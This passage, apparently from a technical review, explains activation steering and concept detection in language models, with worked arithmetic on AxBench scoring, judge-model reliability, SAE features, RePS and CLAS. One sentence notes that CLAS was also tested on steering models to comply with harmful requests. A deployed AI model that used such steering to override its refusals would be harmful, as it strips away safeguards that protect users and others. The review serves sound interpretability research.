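Here b is a learned constant and σ sets low values to zero. The SAE adds the decoder vector, w_dec, when it rebuilds an activation, and researchers add a multiple of it to steer the model. To find the direction for a concept, they look for a feature whose label matches it.

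Since a label may be wrong, Wu and colleagues also used their 144 examples to choose the entry. They recorded each entry's highest activation on every text and picked the entry with the highest AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive text scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. This gives the SAE method the same information as the other methods, though it still selects for detection rather than steering. For the smaller Gemma model, the researchers steered the instruction-tuned version but used SAEs trained on the base version, because none existed for the tuned one.

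A model can also predict a direction from a description of the concept. Wu and colleagues computed ReFT-r1 vectors for about 16,000 concepts and fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B to produce the right vector when given the concept's label. They kept the 500 test concepts out of the training data, although some near-duplicates may have remained. They also learned a map from the vectors of the small Gemma model to those of the large one. The map multiplies a vector by a fixed matrix and adds a constant, and it can convert a new direction without new examples. Both methods require a large set of directions already built in the ordinary way.

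### Which token to use

An average AxBench text has about 120 tokens, including the request, and Wu and colleagues use the activations from every token. The 144 texts for a concept therefore yield around 17,000 activations at each layer. Every token in a positive text is labeled positive, even commas and words like "the", so many tokens labeled positive have little to do with the concept.

Beaglehole and colleagues use only the last token of each prompt. Davarmanesh and colleagues consider four tokens that end every prompt: the marker that opens the header of the assistant's turn, the word "assistant", the marker that closes the header, and a line break. All four come after the prefix and the statement, so attention can bring in information from both. They are also identical in every prompt, so any difference in a token's activations between prompts must come from the earlier text.

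The best of the four may differ between layers as well as between concepts. With four options at each of 32 layers there are 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, possible combinations, far too many to test. Attention-guided selection replaces the search with a rule. When attention gathers information for a token, it spreads a total weight of 1 over that token and the ones before it. The weight that falls on the prefix is

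s(t, p) = A(t, 1) + … + A(t, P)

where A(t, j) is the weight from token t to token j in prompt p, and the prefix occupies positions 1 to P. At each layer, the program finds the highest value of s that each of the four tokens reaches in any prefixed prompt, and selects the token with the highest of these values.

Suppose that in two prompts the opening marker puts weights of 0.10 and 0.50 on the prefix, and the line break puts weights of 0.30 and 0.35 on it. The rule selects the opening marker because it has the highest single weight, 0.50. A rule based on averages would select the line break, whose average is 0.325, compared with 0.30 for the opening marker. Davarmanesh and colleagues tried both averages and a rule that selects the token whose activation differs most between prompts with and without the prefix. They suspect that the latter picks up changes unrelated to the concept, such as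 the shift in position that any prefix causes.

### Binary and graded labels

Most extraction algorithms treat every positive example alike. With binary labels, a prompt with a prefix about the fear of snakes counts as a full example of that fear whether the question is "What is your greatest fear?" or one about the colour of the sky, even though the prefix matters a great deal for the first question and hardly at all for the second.

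Attention-based soft labels replace the 1 with s(t, p), the attention weight that the selected token puts on the prefix in that prompt. Prompts without a prefix keep the label 0. If the weights are 0.5 for the question about fear and 0.1 for the question about the sky, the algorithm has to predict 0.5 and 0.1, so the resulting direction reflects degrees of the concept. Each layer has its own labels because attention weights vary by layer.

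Linear regression, logistic regression and the RFM can all use such labels. Difference in means and PCA cannot in their usual form, because they only sort examples into groups, although a weighted average would be an easy extension. The scheme is weak because attention is an indirect measure. A high weight shows that a token takes in a lot of information from the prefix, but that information could concern the instruction to play a role rather than the fear. Davarmanesh and colleagues call their measure a heuristic and justify it by the steering results.

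Graded labels can also come from people. Beaglehole and colleagues gave the model Amazon reviews of household appliances and trained an RFM on its activations to predict the customers' 1-to-5 ratings. They wanted a sentiment direction that could produce lukewarm reviews as well as glowing or hostile ones. Ratings are easier to interpret than attention weights, but few concepts come with thousands of existing ratings.

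### Which layers to steer

Wu and colleagues extract a direction at one layer and add it at the same layer. Beaglehole and colleagues compute a separate direction for each layer and usually add all of them at once, at every token. Davarmanesh and colleagues do the same but leave out the first layer, where a suitable strength is hard to find.

To choose layers by a rule, Davarmanesh and colleagues use a permutation test, which compares a measurement with what random shuffling would produce. It runs separately for every attention head (each layer has several heads, which gather information in parallel) and every prefixed prompt:

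1. Add up the attention weight from the selected token to the prefix.
2. Shuffle the token's weights among the earlier positions, and add up what now falls on the prefix. The shuffle leaves out the token itself and the first token of the prompt, which tends to attract a large weight whatever it is.
3. Repeat the shuffle 500 times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that put at least as much weight on the prefix as the real arrangement did.
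4. Count the result as significant at the 0.01 level, which allows at most 5 of the 500 shuffles to match the real value.

A layer's concept enrichment score is the share of significant results across all its heads and all prompts. Researchers rank the layers by this score and steer the highest ones, but they still have to choose how many. About 1% of the results would be significant by chance, so a score near 0.01 is not evidence of the concept. A high score shows that information from the prefix enters the selected token at that layer, but adding a vector may affect the answer more at a different layer.

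The number of steered layers also affects the total steering strength, because the additions accumulate in the residual stream. Thirty-one vectors of length 1, all pointing the same way and added at strength 0.6, would by themselves shift the final activation by 18.6. Suitable strengths also differ between models. For steering between human languages, Beaglehole and colleagues tried strengths from 0.2 to 0.7 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 4 to 9 in Gemma 2 9B, although the directions had length 1 in both. The most likely reason is that Gemma's activations are much longer, so a vector of length 1 is a smaller change relative to them. Wu and colleagues allow for such differences by multiplying each strength setting by the direction's highest detection score on their test texts.

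## How detection and steered text are scored

Researchers can check a detector's scores against the known labels of the test passages. Steered text has no such labels, so large evaluations nearly always use a judge model to score it.

### AUROC

The usual score for detection is the AUROC, the share of all pairs of one positive and one negative passage in which the positive scores higher. A tie counts as half a pair. Suppose three positives score 9, 7 and 4, and three negatives score 6, 3 and 1. The positive scores higher in eight of the nine pairs (the exception is 4 against 6), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Random scores give about 0.5, and a direction with the wrong sign gives less than 0.5.

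AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all or adding 100 to each doesn't change it. Researchers can therefore use it to compare methods whose scores are on quite different scales. They also don't have to choose a threshold, which is convenient in a benchmark, but anyone using the detector still needs one, and a high AUROC doesn't show where to set it.

### From token scores to a passage score

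A direction gives a score to every token, but the label belongs to the whole passage, so a program has to combine the token scores into one. Wu and colleagues describe this step inconsistently. The formula in their methods section takes the highest token score, and they refer back to it when they select SAE features and when they describe two other detection methods. In their results section, however, they say they take the mean. The maximum has more support in the paper, but the paper alone doesn't settle which one they used.

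Scoring passages by their maximum token score instead of their mean can reverse the order of two passages. If one passage has token scores of 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0 and another has five scores of 3, the first ranks higher by maximum (9 to 3) and the second ranks higher by mean (3 to 1.8). The maximum suits a concept that appears in a single word, such as the name of a bridge, while the mean suits a tone that runs through the whole text. The maximum also tends to rise with length, because a longer passage has more tokens that might score high by chance.

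### Hard negatives

Most negative passages are easy to recognise, since they have nothing to do with the concept. Wu and colleagues therefore add hard negatives, which use a related word in another sense. GPT-4o mini produces them in four steps:

1. It lists up to ten common English words that are closely related to the concept. For musical instruments, the list might include "organ".
2. It names another common meaning of each word, such as a part of the body.
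3. It checks that the second meaning is unrelated to the concept, and any overlap rules the word out.
4. It writes an answer that uses the word in the second meaning.

A detector that responds only to the word "organ" will give these passages high scores, which lowers its AUROC. GPT-4o mini writes both the positives and the hard negatives, so a direction that detects its style instead of the concept will also fail to separate them.

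The protection varies by concept, because GPT-4o mini is prompted in the first step to list no words for a concept that is very broad or refers to a specific technical term. The test is probably easier for such concepts. Even with hard negatives in the test, a classifier that only counts words reaches an average AUROC of 0.914, so vocabulary alone is enough to separate most pairs.

### When positives are rare

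AUROC does not depend on how common the concept is, but the usefulness of a detector does. Suppose a detector flags 36 of 40 positive passages and 2 of 40 negative ones. Its precision, the share of flagged passages that contain the concept, is 36/38, or 0.95. Its recall, the share of positive passages that it flags, is 36/40, or 0.90. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

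Here F1 is 0.92. Adding 3,600 negatives would reduce positives to about 1% of the texts. At the same false-alarm rate of 5%, the detector would flag 182 negatives along with the 36 positives. Precision would drop to 0.17 and F1 to 0.28, but the AUROC would stay the same.

Wu and colleagues report F1 for both mixtures, with 3,600 extra negatives. They use the threshold that gives the highest F1, and a threshold that flags fewer passages can avoid some of this loss. They don't mention choosing the threshold on separate data, so the F1 scores are probably slightly too high. Even 1% is higher than the real frequency of many concepts, since far fewer than one text in a hundred expresses a fear of marriage.

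### Three marks and a harmonic mean

For steering, Wu and colleagues take instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of user requests, and limit each answer to 128 tokens. The answers are open-ended, so a direction can't score well just by making one multiple-choice letter more likely. GPT-4o mini then gives each answer three separate scores of 0, 1 or 2, for the presence of the concept, following the instruction and fluency. Each score has its own prompt, and GPT-4o mini writes a short explanation before giving it.

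Wu and colleagues first tried a single prompt for an overall mark, but the judge's mark usually didn't reflect a missing concept if the answer followed the instruction. They added the fluency mark because disconnected words about the concept and the instruction could otherwise score well. Three marks for each of 70,000 answers come to 210,000 judgements for one method at one layer. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) also uses 500 concepts, but applies its more resource-intensive measures to only 50 of them.

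The harmonic mean turns the three marks into one score:

score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/instruction + 1/fluency)

For marks of 2, 1 and 1, this is 3 / (0.5 + 1 + 1) = 1.2. If any mark is 0, the score is 0 by convention. Apart from the order of the marks, these are the possible results without a zero, together with one example that has a zero:

| Marks | Ordinary mean | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 2.00 | 2.0 |
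| 2, 2, 1 | 1.67 | 1.5 |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.33 | 1.2 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2, 2, 0 | 1.33 | 0.0 |

An ordinary mean would give the same score to a mediocre answer (2, 1, 1) and one that fails completely on one count (2, 2, 0). With the harmonic mean, no answer can score between 0 and 1, so an average of 0.5 over many answers means that at least half of them got a zero on at least one count.

Despite its name, the instruction mark measures only whether the answer is on the same topic as the instruction. The judge is prompted to ignore coherence and informativeness, so an answer about natural selection that gets the biology wrong can still earn a 2.

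In an appendix example, Wu and colleagues asked Gemma 2 9B to explain natural selection while they steered it towards "positive sentiments and descriptions of enjoyable experiences". At high strength, the model wrote about sunshine, laughter and picnics and never mentioned evolution. The printed marks are 0 for the concept, 2 for the instruction and 1 for fluency, almost the reverse of what a reader would give. The preceding example has the same three marks, so this may be a copying mistake. The overall score is 0 either way, so averages of that score would not reveal this kind of error.

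### Five questions and the best strength

The benchmark of 512 concepts uses a simpler scoring rule. Davarmanesh and colleagues ask the steered model the same five questions for every concept in a class, and GPT-4o judges, yes or no, whether each reply expresses the concept. They repeat this at several steering strengths and keep the best result for each question. A concept's score is the average over the five questions, so it can be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1.

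This benchmark's success rates, such as 78.2% with automatic token choice, are therefore percentages of concept-question pairs, although Davarmanesh and colleagues describe them as percentages of concepts. A rate of 80% for fears could mean that 80% of the fears pass on every question, or that every fear passes on 80% of the questions.

A direction can pass this test more easily than AxBench's. One question for fears is "What is the scariest thing in the world?", which already calls for a fear, so steering only has to determine which one. AxBench may require a model to bring enjoyable experiences into an explanation of natural selection. This test's sample questions also limit answers to 20 words, which gives the text little room to become incoherent, and its single yes-or-no score doesn't rate fluency separately.

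Scores depend a good deal on how strict the judge is. For the fear of bacteria, Davarmanesh and colleagues present an answer about tapeworms in contaminated water as an improvement over one about a nightmare. The tapeworm answer is closer, but a strict judge would reject it because tapeworms are animals.

Neither rule records why an answer failed. In AxBench, an ordinary answer without the concept and an irrelevant answer full of it both score 0, though the steering should be stronger in the first case and weaker in the second. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026), which covers 150 concepts, distinguishes under-steering from over-steering, which is more useful for adjusting the strength than a zero. Its judge counts empty answers, gibberish and replies that ignore the question (for example, one full of emojis) as over-steered.

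### Choosing the strength

The same direction can look weak or powerful depending on the steering strength. In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) extracted directions for ten personality traits and had a judge score the steered answers from 0 to 100. The average score for nervousness was 13.0 without steering, 45.6 at strength 1 and 96.8 at strength 2. They report averages at four strengths, so readers can see the trend. Researchers testing hundreds of concepts usually want one number for each, so they need a rule for choosing the strength.

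Wu and colleagues split the ten instructions for each concept into two halves. They choose the best of 14 strengths on the first half and report its score on the second, so a strength that does well by chance on the first half doesn't inflate the reported score. Because the choice rests on only five answers per strength, it will sometimes miss the best one. But someone who tunes a direction on a few examples and then uses it on new requests faces the same problem, so the score is a fair estimate of what that person would get.

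Davarmanesh and colleagues instead choose the strength separately for each question, using the same answers that they score. If one strength works for three of five questions and another works for the other two, the concept gets a perfect score even though no single strength works for more than three. A perfect score therefore means only that some strength works for each question, and a user would not know in advance which one to choose.

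### The best of several tries

Taking the best of several results also increases the number of false successes. Suppose a judge wrongly says yes to 5% of failed answers, and the researchers try six strengths, as Davarmanesh and colleagues did for directions with binary labels in Llama 3.1 8B. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success is

1 − 0.95⁶ = 0.265

or 26.5%. With ten strengths, the number they used for soft labels, it is 40.1%. Errors on similar answers are unlikely to be fully independent, so the real inflation would be smaller.

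The 5% is an assumption, and the published results suggest that the true figure is much lower for some classes. When Davarmanesh and colleagues extracted directions from the word "assistant" in the header, only 6.7% of the pairs for people who love a place passed, even with six tries each. False successes were therefore at most 6.7% in that test, and presumably fewer because some passes were real. That is far below the 26.5% implied by the 5% assumption. The results for moods don't set a similarly low limit, because about half of the pairs passed even with the worst combination of token and algorithm.

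Real but unreliable successes are a bigger concern, because scoring only the best of several tries can make a method that usually fails look dependable. If a direction works 30% of the time at each strength, at least one of six independent tries will succeed 88% of the time.

Soft labels still did better than binary ones when Davarmanesh and colleagues gave both the wider range. The average for binary labels over the five classes stayed at about 78%, while soft labels reached about 95%, so having ten tries instead of six doesn't explain soft labels' advantage.

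The same check gives a rough idea of how much chance affects the results. The wider range includes all six original strengths, so keeping the best result should never lower a score. Yet the rate for places fell from 78% to 73%, and for experts from 79% to 77%. Most likely, the model produced different answers in the second run, or the judge marked them differently. A difference of a few points between two methods on one class is therefore weak evidence that one is better.

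### Emotional tone as people perceive it

In *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate steered text. They computed difference-in-means directions for anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise, and added them at every layer of an uncensored version of Llama 3 8B. For each of 19 prompts, they generated texts for each emotion at eight strengths, from 0 to 0.35.

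The researchers recruited 227 native English speakers online and excluded 37 who did badly on a test of recognising emotions in text or finished suspiciously fast. Each of the remaining 190 rated the 48 texts for one prompt in random order, and every text had ten raters. They rated each text from 0 to 7 on each emotion and on comprehensibility.

Between the lowest and highest steering strengths, average ratings rose from 0.75 to 4.86 for disgust and from 0.85 to 4.80 for fear. Ratings for joy, sadness and anger rose less, and those for surprise fell from 1.47 to 1.18. People can evidently perceive the effect of steering for five of the six emotions.

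Diallo and colleagues compared these ratings with scores from a small model trained to classify emotions. The correlation was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. The abstract describes this as agreement on quality, but the correlations are for emotional intensity. Each correlation also uses only eight data points, the average ratings at the eight steering strengths. Two measures that both rise with strength will correlate highly even if they often disagree about individual texts.

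Human raters disagreed a good deal about individual texts, so one person's opinion is a poor standard for testing a judge. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and near 0 when they don't agree at all, was only 0.05 to 0.43 for a single rater. For the average of ten raters, it was 0.71 to 0.87, except for surprise, where it was 0.28.

The classifier's scores also differed from the human ratings in ways that a correlation doesn't show. Its scores for disgust and fear came close to the maximum at high steering strength, whereas the average human rating never exceeded 5 out of 7. People also rated text steered towards anger as disgusted and sad. The classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the emotions, so it can't give high scores to several at once and may miss side effects on neighbouring emotions.

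The Llama model that wrote the texts also rated their comprehensibility. Its ratings and the human ratings began to fall at about the same steering strength. The study supports using automatic scores to track trends in emotion and comprehensibility, but it doesn't test a judge model on hundreds of different concepts.

### Judges compared with other judges

Feng and colleagues gave the same steered answers to three judges from different companies: GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each judge scored the answers from 0 to 100, giving 40 averages per judge, one for each of ten traits at each of four steering strengths. For the same trait and strength, the judges' averages never differed by more than 3.4 points, so the trends don't depend on one company's model. But all three judges could share the same bias, and agreement on averages is only weak evidence that they agree on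 single answers.

Two judges can agree on the overall effect of steering but often disagree about individual answers. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) used judges from DeepSeek and OpenAI to decide whether a steered answer was better than the unsteered one, worse or tied. For the main method, the overall advantage of steering was 15.25% according to one judge and 15.42% according to the other. However, they gave the same verdict in only 59.2% of 7,200 individual comparisons. Cohen's kappa was 0.393, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Without the ties, agreement rose to 73.0%. Rewording the judge's instruction changed individual verdicts about as much as changing the judge did.

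The five answers that determine a concept's score are too few for random errors to cancel out, as they do over thousands of comparisons. If a judge makes a mistake on one answer in ten, about 41% of concepts with five judgements will have at least one mistake (1 − 0.9⁵). An overall rate can therefore be fairly accurate even when the list of failed concepts is not. Averages can also be unreliable. For one method based on linear probes, the same two judges put the advantage at 1.50% and 8.08%.

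### Judges compared with people

Feng and colleagues also had three experts rate 200 answers without knowing the steering strengths. The average correlation with the experts' mean rating was 0.91 for both GPT-4.1 mini and Claude. That is high, but the steering strengths ranged from −1 to 2, and raters agree on an order more easily when the differences between answers are large.

Other checks found weaker agreement. *MetaSteer* had GPT-4o mini (the judge in AxBench) and one postgraduate student score the same 50 outputs of earlier steering methods, and their intraclass correlation was about 0.70. With only one human rater, we can't tell how much of the disagreement came from the judge. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) had three annotators decide whether 200 steered outputs showed a reasoning strategy more clearly than the unsteered versions. Judge models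 agreed with them 82% of the time, ranging from 75% for planning to 85% for understanding the problem.

Agreement also depends on what the judge assesses. *Steering Without Breaking* (2026) used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to label text from diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing it from left to right. On a sample of 100 texts, human annotators accepted 99% of its labels for sentiment, 97% for topic, 89% for formality and 73% for fluency. They reviewed the judge's labels rather than giving their own, which tends to raise agreement. The low fluency figure matters for AxBench, where a mistaken 0 for fluency makes the overall score 0. AxBench's fluency scale is coarser, though, and a judge may well find it easier to recognise gibberish than to distinguish a 3 from a 4 on a finer scale.

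### Reducing judge error

Judges may also accept a related concept in place of the right one. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) compared four open-weight judges and then revised the prompt for "evil" to include examples of related concepts that should not count. Writing such examples for 500 concepts would be laborious, and a language model that writes them may misjudge which concepts should count.

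Another precaution is to hide from the judge which text was steered. In *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026), GPT-4o is given three answers in shuffled order: one without steering, one steered with the concept direction, and one steered with a random direction of the same length. It scores each answer for the presence of the concept and for keeping to the task, and flags severe breakdowns such as endless repetition. A judge that tends to find the concept everywhere will give all three answers high concept scores, which exposes the bias.

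Hiding the source of a text from the judge doesn't help if the training data reflect the judge's own interpretation of the concept. In AxBench, GPT-4o mini both writes the positive examples and scores the steered answers. A direction that reproduces the model's peculiar interpretation of a label could therefore score better than one that matches what people understand by it. Using a different model as the judge would reduce this risk, but both models may misinterpret the label in the same way.

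The effect of judge errors on a success rate is easy to calculate. If t is the true rate, s the share of real successes that the judge accepts and f the share of failures that it accepts, then

measured rate = s × t + f × (1 − t)

With s = 0.95 and f = 0.10, a true rate of 10% becomes 18.5%, and a true rate of 90% becomes 86.5%. The better method still scores higher, but by a smaller margin. The ranking can change if f differs between methods, for example because one method tends to repeat words about the concept and the judge mistakes the repetition for success. Human raters need to check a sample of answers from each method, because good average accuracy across all methods could hide such a difference.

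## Detection and steering compared across methods

A fair comparison must test all methods on the same concepts and score them by the same rule. Wu and colleagues built AxBench for this purpose in January 2025. They tested more than ten methods on Gemma 2 2B and 9B, at two layers of each model.

### The AxBench results

The table gives averages over the four lists of 500 concepts. Detection scores are AUROCs, and steering scores run from 0 to 2.

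| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT | not tested | 0.741 |
| LoRA | not tested | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen by detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| LAT | 0.712 | 0.127 |
| PCA | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SSV | 0.912 | 0.026 |

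Prompting does not edit the activations directly. For steering, GPT-4o mini writes an instruction telling the model to work the concept into its answers, and the program puts it before the user's request. For detection, a language model reads the passage and judges whether it contains the concept. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a light form of fine-tuning that adds the product of two narrow, trained matrices to some of the model's weight matrices. LoReFT (low-rank representation fine-tuning) instead trains a small change to the activations, whose size and direction depend on the activation being changed.

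The detection scores of difference in means, the probe, ReFT-r1 and prompting are all within 0.013 of each other. Counting words does almost as well, so the test provides little evidence about which of the four is best. SAE features chosen by label score clearly lower, but much of the gap comes from the labels. When Wu and colleagues chose features using labelled examples instead, the score rose from 0.695 to 0.917.

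Steering scores differ far more between methods than detection scores do. Each answer scores either 0 or between 1 and 2. The best simple direction averages 0.239, so between 12% and 24% of its answers score above zero and the rest fail. The share above zero is 45% to 89% for prompting and 5% to 10% for the probe.

Prompting's lead comes from its scores on the larger model. Prompting and LoReFT both average about 0.71 on Gemma 2 2B, but on Gemma 2 9B prompting rises to 1.07 and LoReFT only to 0.77, presumably because the larger model is better at following instructions. Simple directions score higher at the earlier of the two layers tested in each model. Difference in means, for example, drops from 0.30 at the earlier layer to 0.18 at the later one on the 2B model, and from 0.32 to 0.16 on the 9B model. Each layer has a different list of concepts, which may explain part of the difference.

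Wu and colleagues also report how often each method beats the SAE method. These win rates differ between their text and their table, so the average scores are safer to rely on.

### Why a good detector can steer badly

A direction's detection score is a poor basis for choosing it for steering. In AxBench, the probe has nearly the best detection score but nearly the worst steering score. Choosing SAE features by detection raised their AUROC by 0.22 and slightly lowered their steering score.

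Beaglehole and colleagues argued in 2025 that the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best steers towards it. A simple case shows how. Suppose that a concept adds 1 to the first number of an activation, while the subject of the text shifts the activation by some multiple of (10,1). An activation is then

h = y × (1,0) + n × (10,1)

where y is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if not, and n depends on the subject. A probe with the weights (1,−10) gives the score y + 10n − 10n = y, so it detects the concept perfectly whatever the subject is. Scaled to length 1, however, this vector is about (0.10,−1.00). Adding it moves the activation a tenth of a step along the concept and a whole step along a dimension that the concept doesn't affect.

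Difference in means, by contrast, steers well but detects poorly in this example. If both groups of texts cover the same subjects, the shifts cancel and the result is (1,0), which is exactly the change that the concept makes. Used as a detector, this vector gives the score y + 10n, which mostly measures the subject. The data in AxBench can't be this extreme, since the two methods detect about equally well there, but difference in means does steer better, as expected (0.239 against 0.098).

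The same reasoning explains why a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has separate vectors for reading and writing. In *Steering LLMs?*, a defence of SAEs, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) draw on an argument from brain imaging that a vector used to read out a signal may also contain weights that only cancel noise. They therefore treat the decoder vector, which rebuilds the activation, as the representation of the concept.

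Difference in means also steers poorly in AxBench, so cancelled noise can't be the whole explanation. Its direction comes from tokens of finished texts that already contain the concept, so it may partly represent that a text has mentioned bridges, for example. That is useful for detection but need not make the model bring bridges up. LoReFT, LoRA and ReFT-r1 avoid this problem because their changes to the model are trained to make the example answers more probable, and they are the three best steering methods apart from prompting. SSV is also trained on answers and still comes last, but Wu and colleagues chose its settings by how well it detected concepts.

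### Training on pairs of answers

The trained methods in AxBench learn only to make answers with the concept probable. In May 2025, Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, proposed an objective that also uses the answers the model should avoid. They call it reference-free preference steering (RePS). For each request x, the training data contain an answer with the concept, y⁺, and an ordinary answer without it, y⁻. While the steering vector is active, training tries to increase

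Δ = (β / length of y⁺) × log P(y⁺ | x) − (1 / length of y⁻) × log P(y⁻ | x)

Dividing by length stops long answers from counting more than short ones. The weight β is the amount by which the unsteered model prefers the ordinary answer:

β = max(log P(y⁻ | x) − log P(y⁺ | x), 1)

If the unsteered model assigns a log probability of −40 to the ordinary answer and −100 to the answer with the concept, β is 60. Training then weights the less likely answer far more heavily than it would if the two were equally probable.

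A second term trains the vector for suppression. It removes the part of an activation that points along the vector and rewards the model for preferring the ordinary answer:

new h = h − (max(0, h · w) / (w · w)) × w

For w = (3,−1) and the activation h = (4,1), h · w = 11 and w · w = 10. Removing the component of h along w gives (4,1) − 1.1 × (3,−1) = (0.7,2.1), which has a detection score of 0.

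BiPO, an older objective for preference pairs, compares the steered model with the original, which keeps the two close. Wu, Yu and colleagues argue that this defeats the purpose of steering, which is often meant to produce text the original model would hardly ever write, such as a programming answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge.

RePS beat two other training objectives, BiPO and the ordinary one from AxBench, across four Gemma models. It also came closer to the performance of prompting, though prompting stayed ahead. Each objective was used to train single vectors, LoRA and LoReFT. The tests on Gemma 2 2B and 9B used the four AxBench lists of 500 concepts, while those on Gemma 3 12B and 27B used 100 concepts drawn from one of those lists.

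The Gemma 2 results are almost directly comparable with AxBench's, since they use the same models, concepts and type of test. For training, however, Wu, Yu and colleagues added an ordinary answer to every request that had only a steered one, and they varied the steering strength at random. They used the same random strengths with the ordinary objective, so the random strengths can't explain why RePS does better. The Gemma 3 results are harder to compare with AxBench because they cover fewer concepts, and the labels for those concepts came from SAEs of a different model.

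### The defence of sparse autoencoders

AxBench tests whether the SAE feature that matches a concept can steer a model towards it. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) objects that some features respond to a concept in the text the model reads, while others affect the text it writes. A feature of the first kind can have an accurate label and still do almost nothing when researchers amplify it. Selecting features by their effect on the output made SAE steering two to three times as good on AxBench. Applied to the average SAE score of 0.165, such a gain would give 0.33 to 0.50, above difference in means but below LoRA's 0.615.

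Jørgensen and Hansen went further in May 2026 and claimed that SAEs can steer about as well as LoRA. They worked with Gemma 2 9B at layers 17 and 32, and replaced the labels that language models had written with labels from people. Their source was 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post with its topics. The procedure has four steps:

1. For every post, measure the share of tokens on which a feature is active. If the share exceeds a threshold, the feature predicts the tag.
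2. Score every pair of feature and tag by an F1 score, adjusted so that common and rare tags are comparable.
3. Drop tags with fewer than 50 posts, and features that have little effect on the model's output.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs.

For steering, the chosen feature was held at a fixed value while the model answered 20 AlpacaEval requests. This was repeated for 20 values between 100 and 575. The best value was chosen using part of the answers and scored on the rest. When steered with the "alcohol" feature, the model translated "good evening" into French correctly and then advised the user to drink responsibly, an answer that scored 1.5 out of 2.

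With tags from several forums as labels, SAE steering had average scores similar to LoRA's in AxBench. Prompting scored higher still, and its scores also rose with the new labels, probably because a tag such as "baseball" is easier for a model to understand than a typical SAE label. Some of the improvement in SAE scores may therefore come from easier concepts. But on the judge's concept score alone, SAE steering came close to prompting with the new labels and was clearly behind with the old ones. Easier concepts don't readily explain why that gap would shrink.

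These results can't be compared directly with AxBench's, mainly because the concepts are chosen differently. AxBench fixes the list of concepts first, and the method has to steer towards all of them. Jørgensen and Hansen start with about 131,000 features and all the tags of a forum, and test only the pairs that match best. They show that some SAE features steer well towards concepts that people can name, but their test doesn't measure how often an SAE has a good feature for a concept chosen by someone else.

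Their control supports this reading. They tested 100 random features with the original labels and got scores close to those in AxBench. The original result therefore seems sound for features with those labels. Even under the original labels, the features their procedure selected steered better than random ones, so the choice of feature matters as well as the label.

AxBench chooses a steering strength for each concept, which rules out another explanation for its low scores, Jørgensen and Hansen's claim that it used one strength for all features. Mistakes by the judge are a more plausible cause. When scoring the concept "training", the judge gave no credit to a picture of a house made from the word "hypertrophy" (muscle growth), and when scoring "spain", it gave none to a code comment in Spanish. Such mistakes lower the scores of any method that produces related words instead of the concept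 itself.

Choosing features by detection didn't help in AxBench, but Jørgensen and Hansen choose mainly by detection and their features steer well. They were surprised that removing the check on output made only a modest difference to their results. The likely explanation is that they keep only the 50 best matches among a huge number of pairs, and these probably fit their tags closely, while the best detector for a given concept may be only loosely related to it. Their success may not extend to other models, since they could not steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the SAEs available for it.

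### A strength that depends on the activation

All the simple methods add the same vector to every activation, even to one that already expresses the concept, such as (5,1) in the two-dimensional example at the start. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, propose to compute the strength from the activation itself. Their method, CLAS, uses

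new h = h + (c · h + c₀) × w

The concept direction w stays fixed, and training adjusts the vector c and the number c₀ at each layer. With w = (3,−1), c = (−0.25,0) and c₀ = 1.25, the strength is 1 for the negative mean, (1,2), and 0 for (5,1). Steering therefore moves (1,2) to the positive mean, (4,1), and leaves (5,1) unchanged.

Hsu and colleagues tested CLAS in April 2026 on four models and 11 tasks. The tasks include positive sentiment, pompous vocabulary, translation, step-by-step arithmetic and writing C++ where the model would write Python. They derived the direction for each task from up to 200 labelled prompts and trained the strength on 10 requests with model answers. GPT-5 mini or an exact-match program scored the answers to 50 new requests. The next table gives average scores in per cent for ten of the tasks. It leaves out the eleventh, making the model comply with harmful requests,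 because LoRA and ReFT failed at it completely.

| Model | CLAS | Fixed strength | LoRA | ReFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86.3 | 64.0 | 78.8 | 76.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4 | 75.1 | 77.9 | 84.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 74.6 | 82.9 | 73.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 58.3 | 52.5 | 62.4 | 65.1 |

CLAS beats steering at a fixed strength on all four models, and it beats both kinds of fine-tuning on all but the smallest model. Both steering methods use the same directions, so the directions can't explain CLAS's gain over a fixed strength. However, CLAS learns thousands of numbers per layer from the example answers, which makes it a hybrid of steering and fine-tuning, while the fixed-strength method uses the same examples to choose a single number. CLAS is also quicker to set up. On Qwen, it trained in 168 seconds, while the search for a fixed strength took about an hour.

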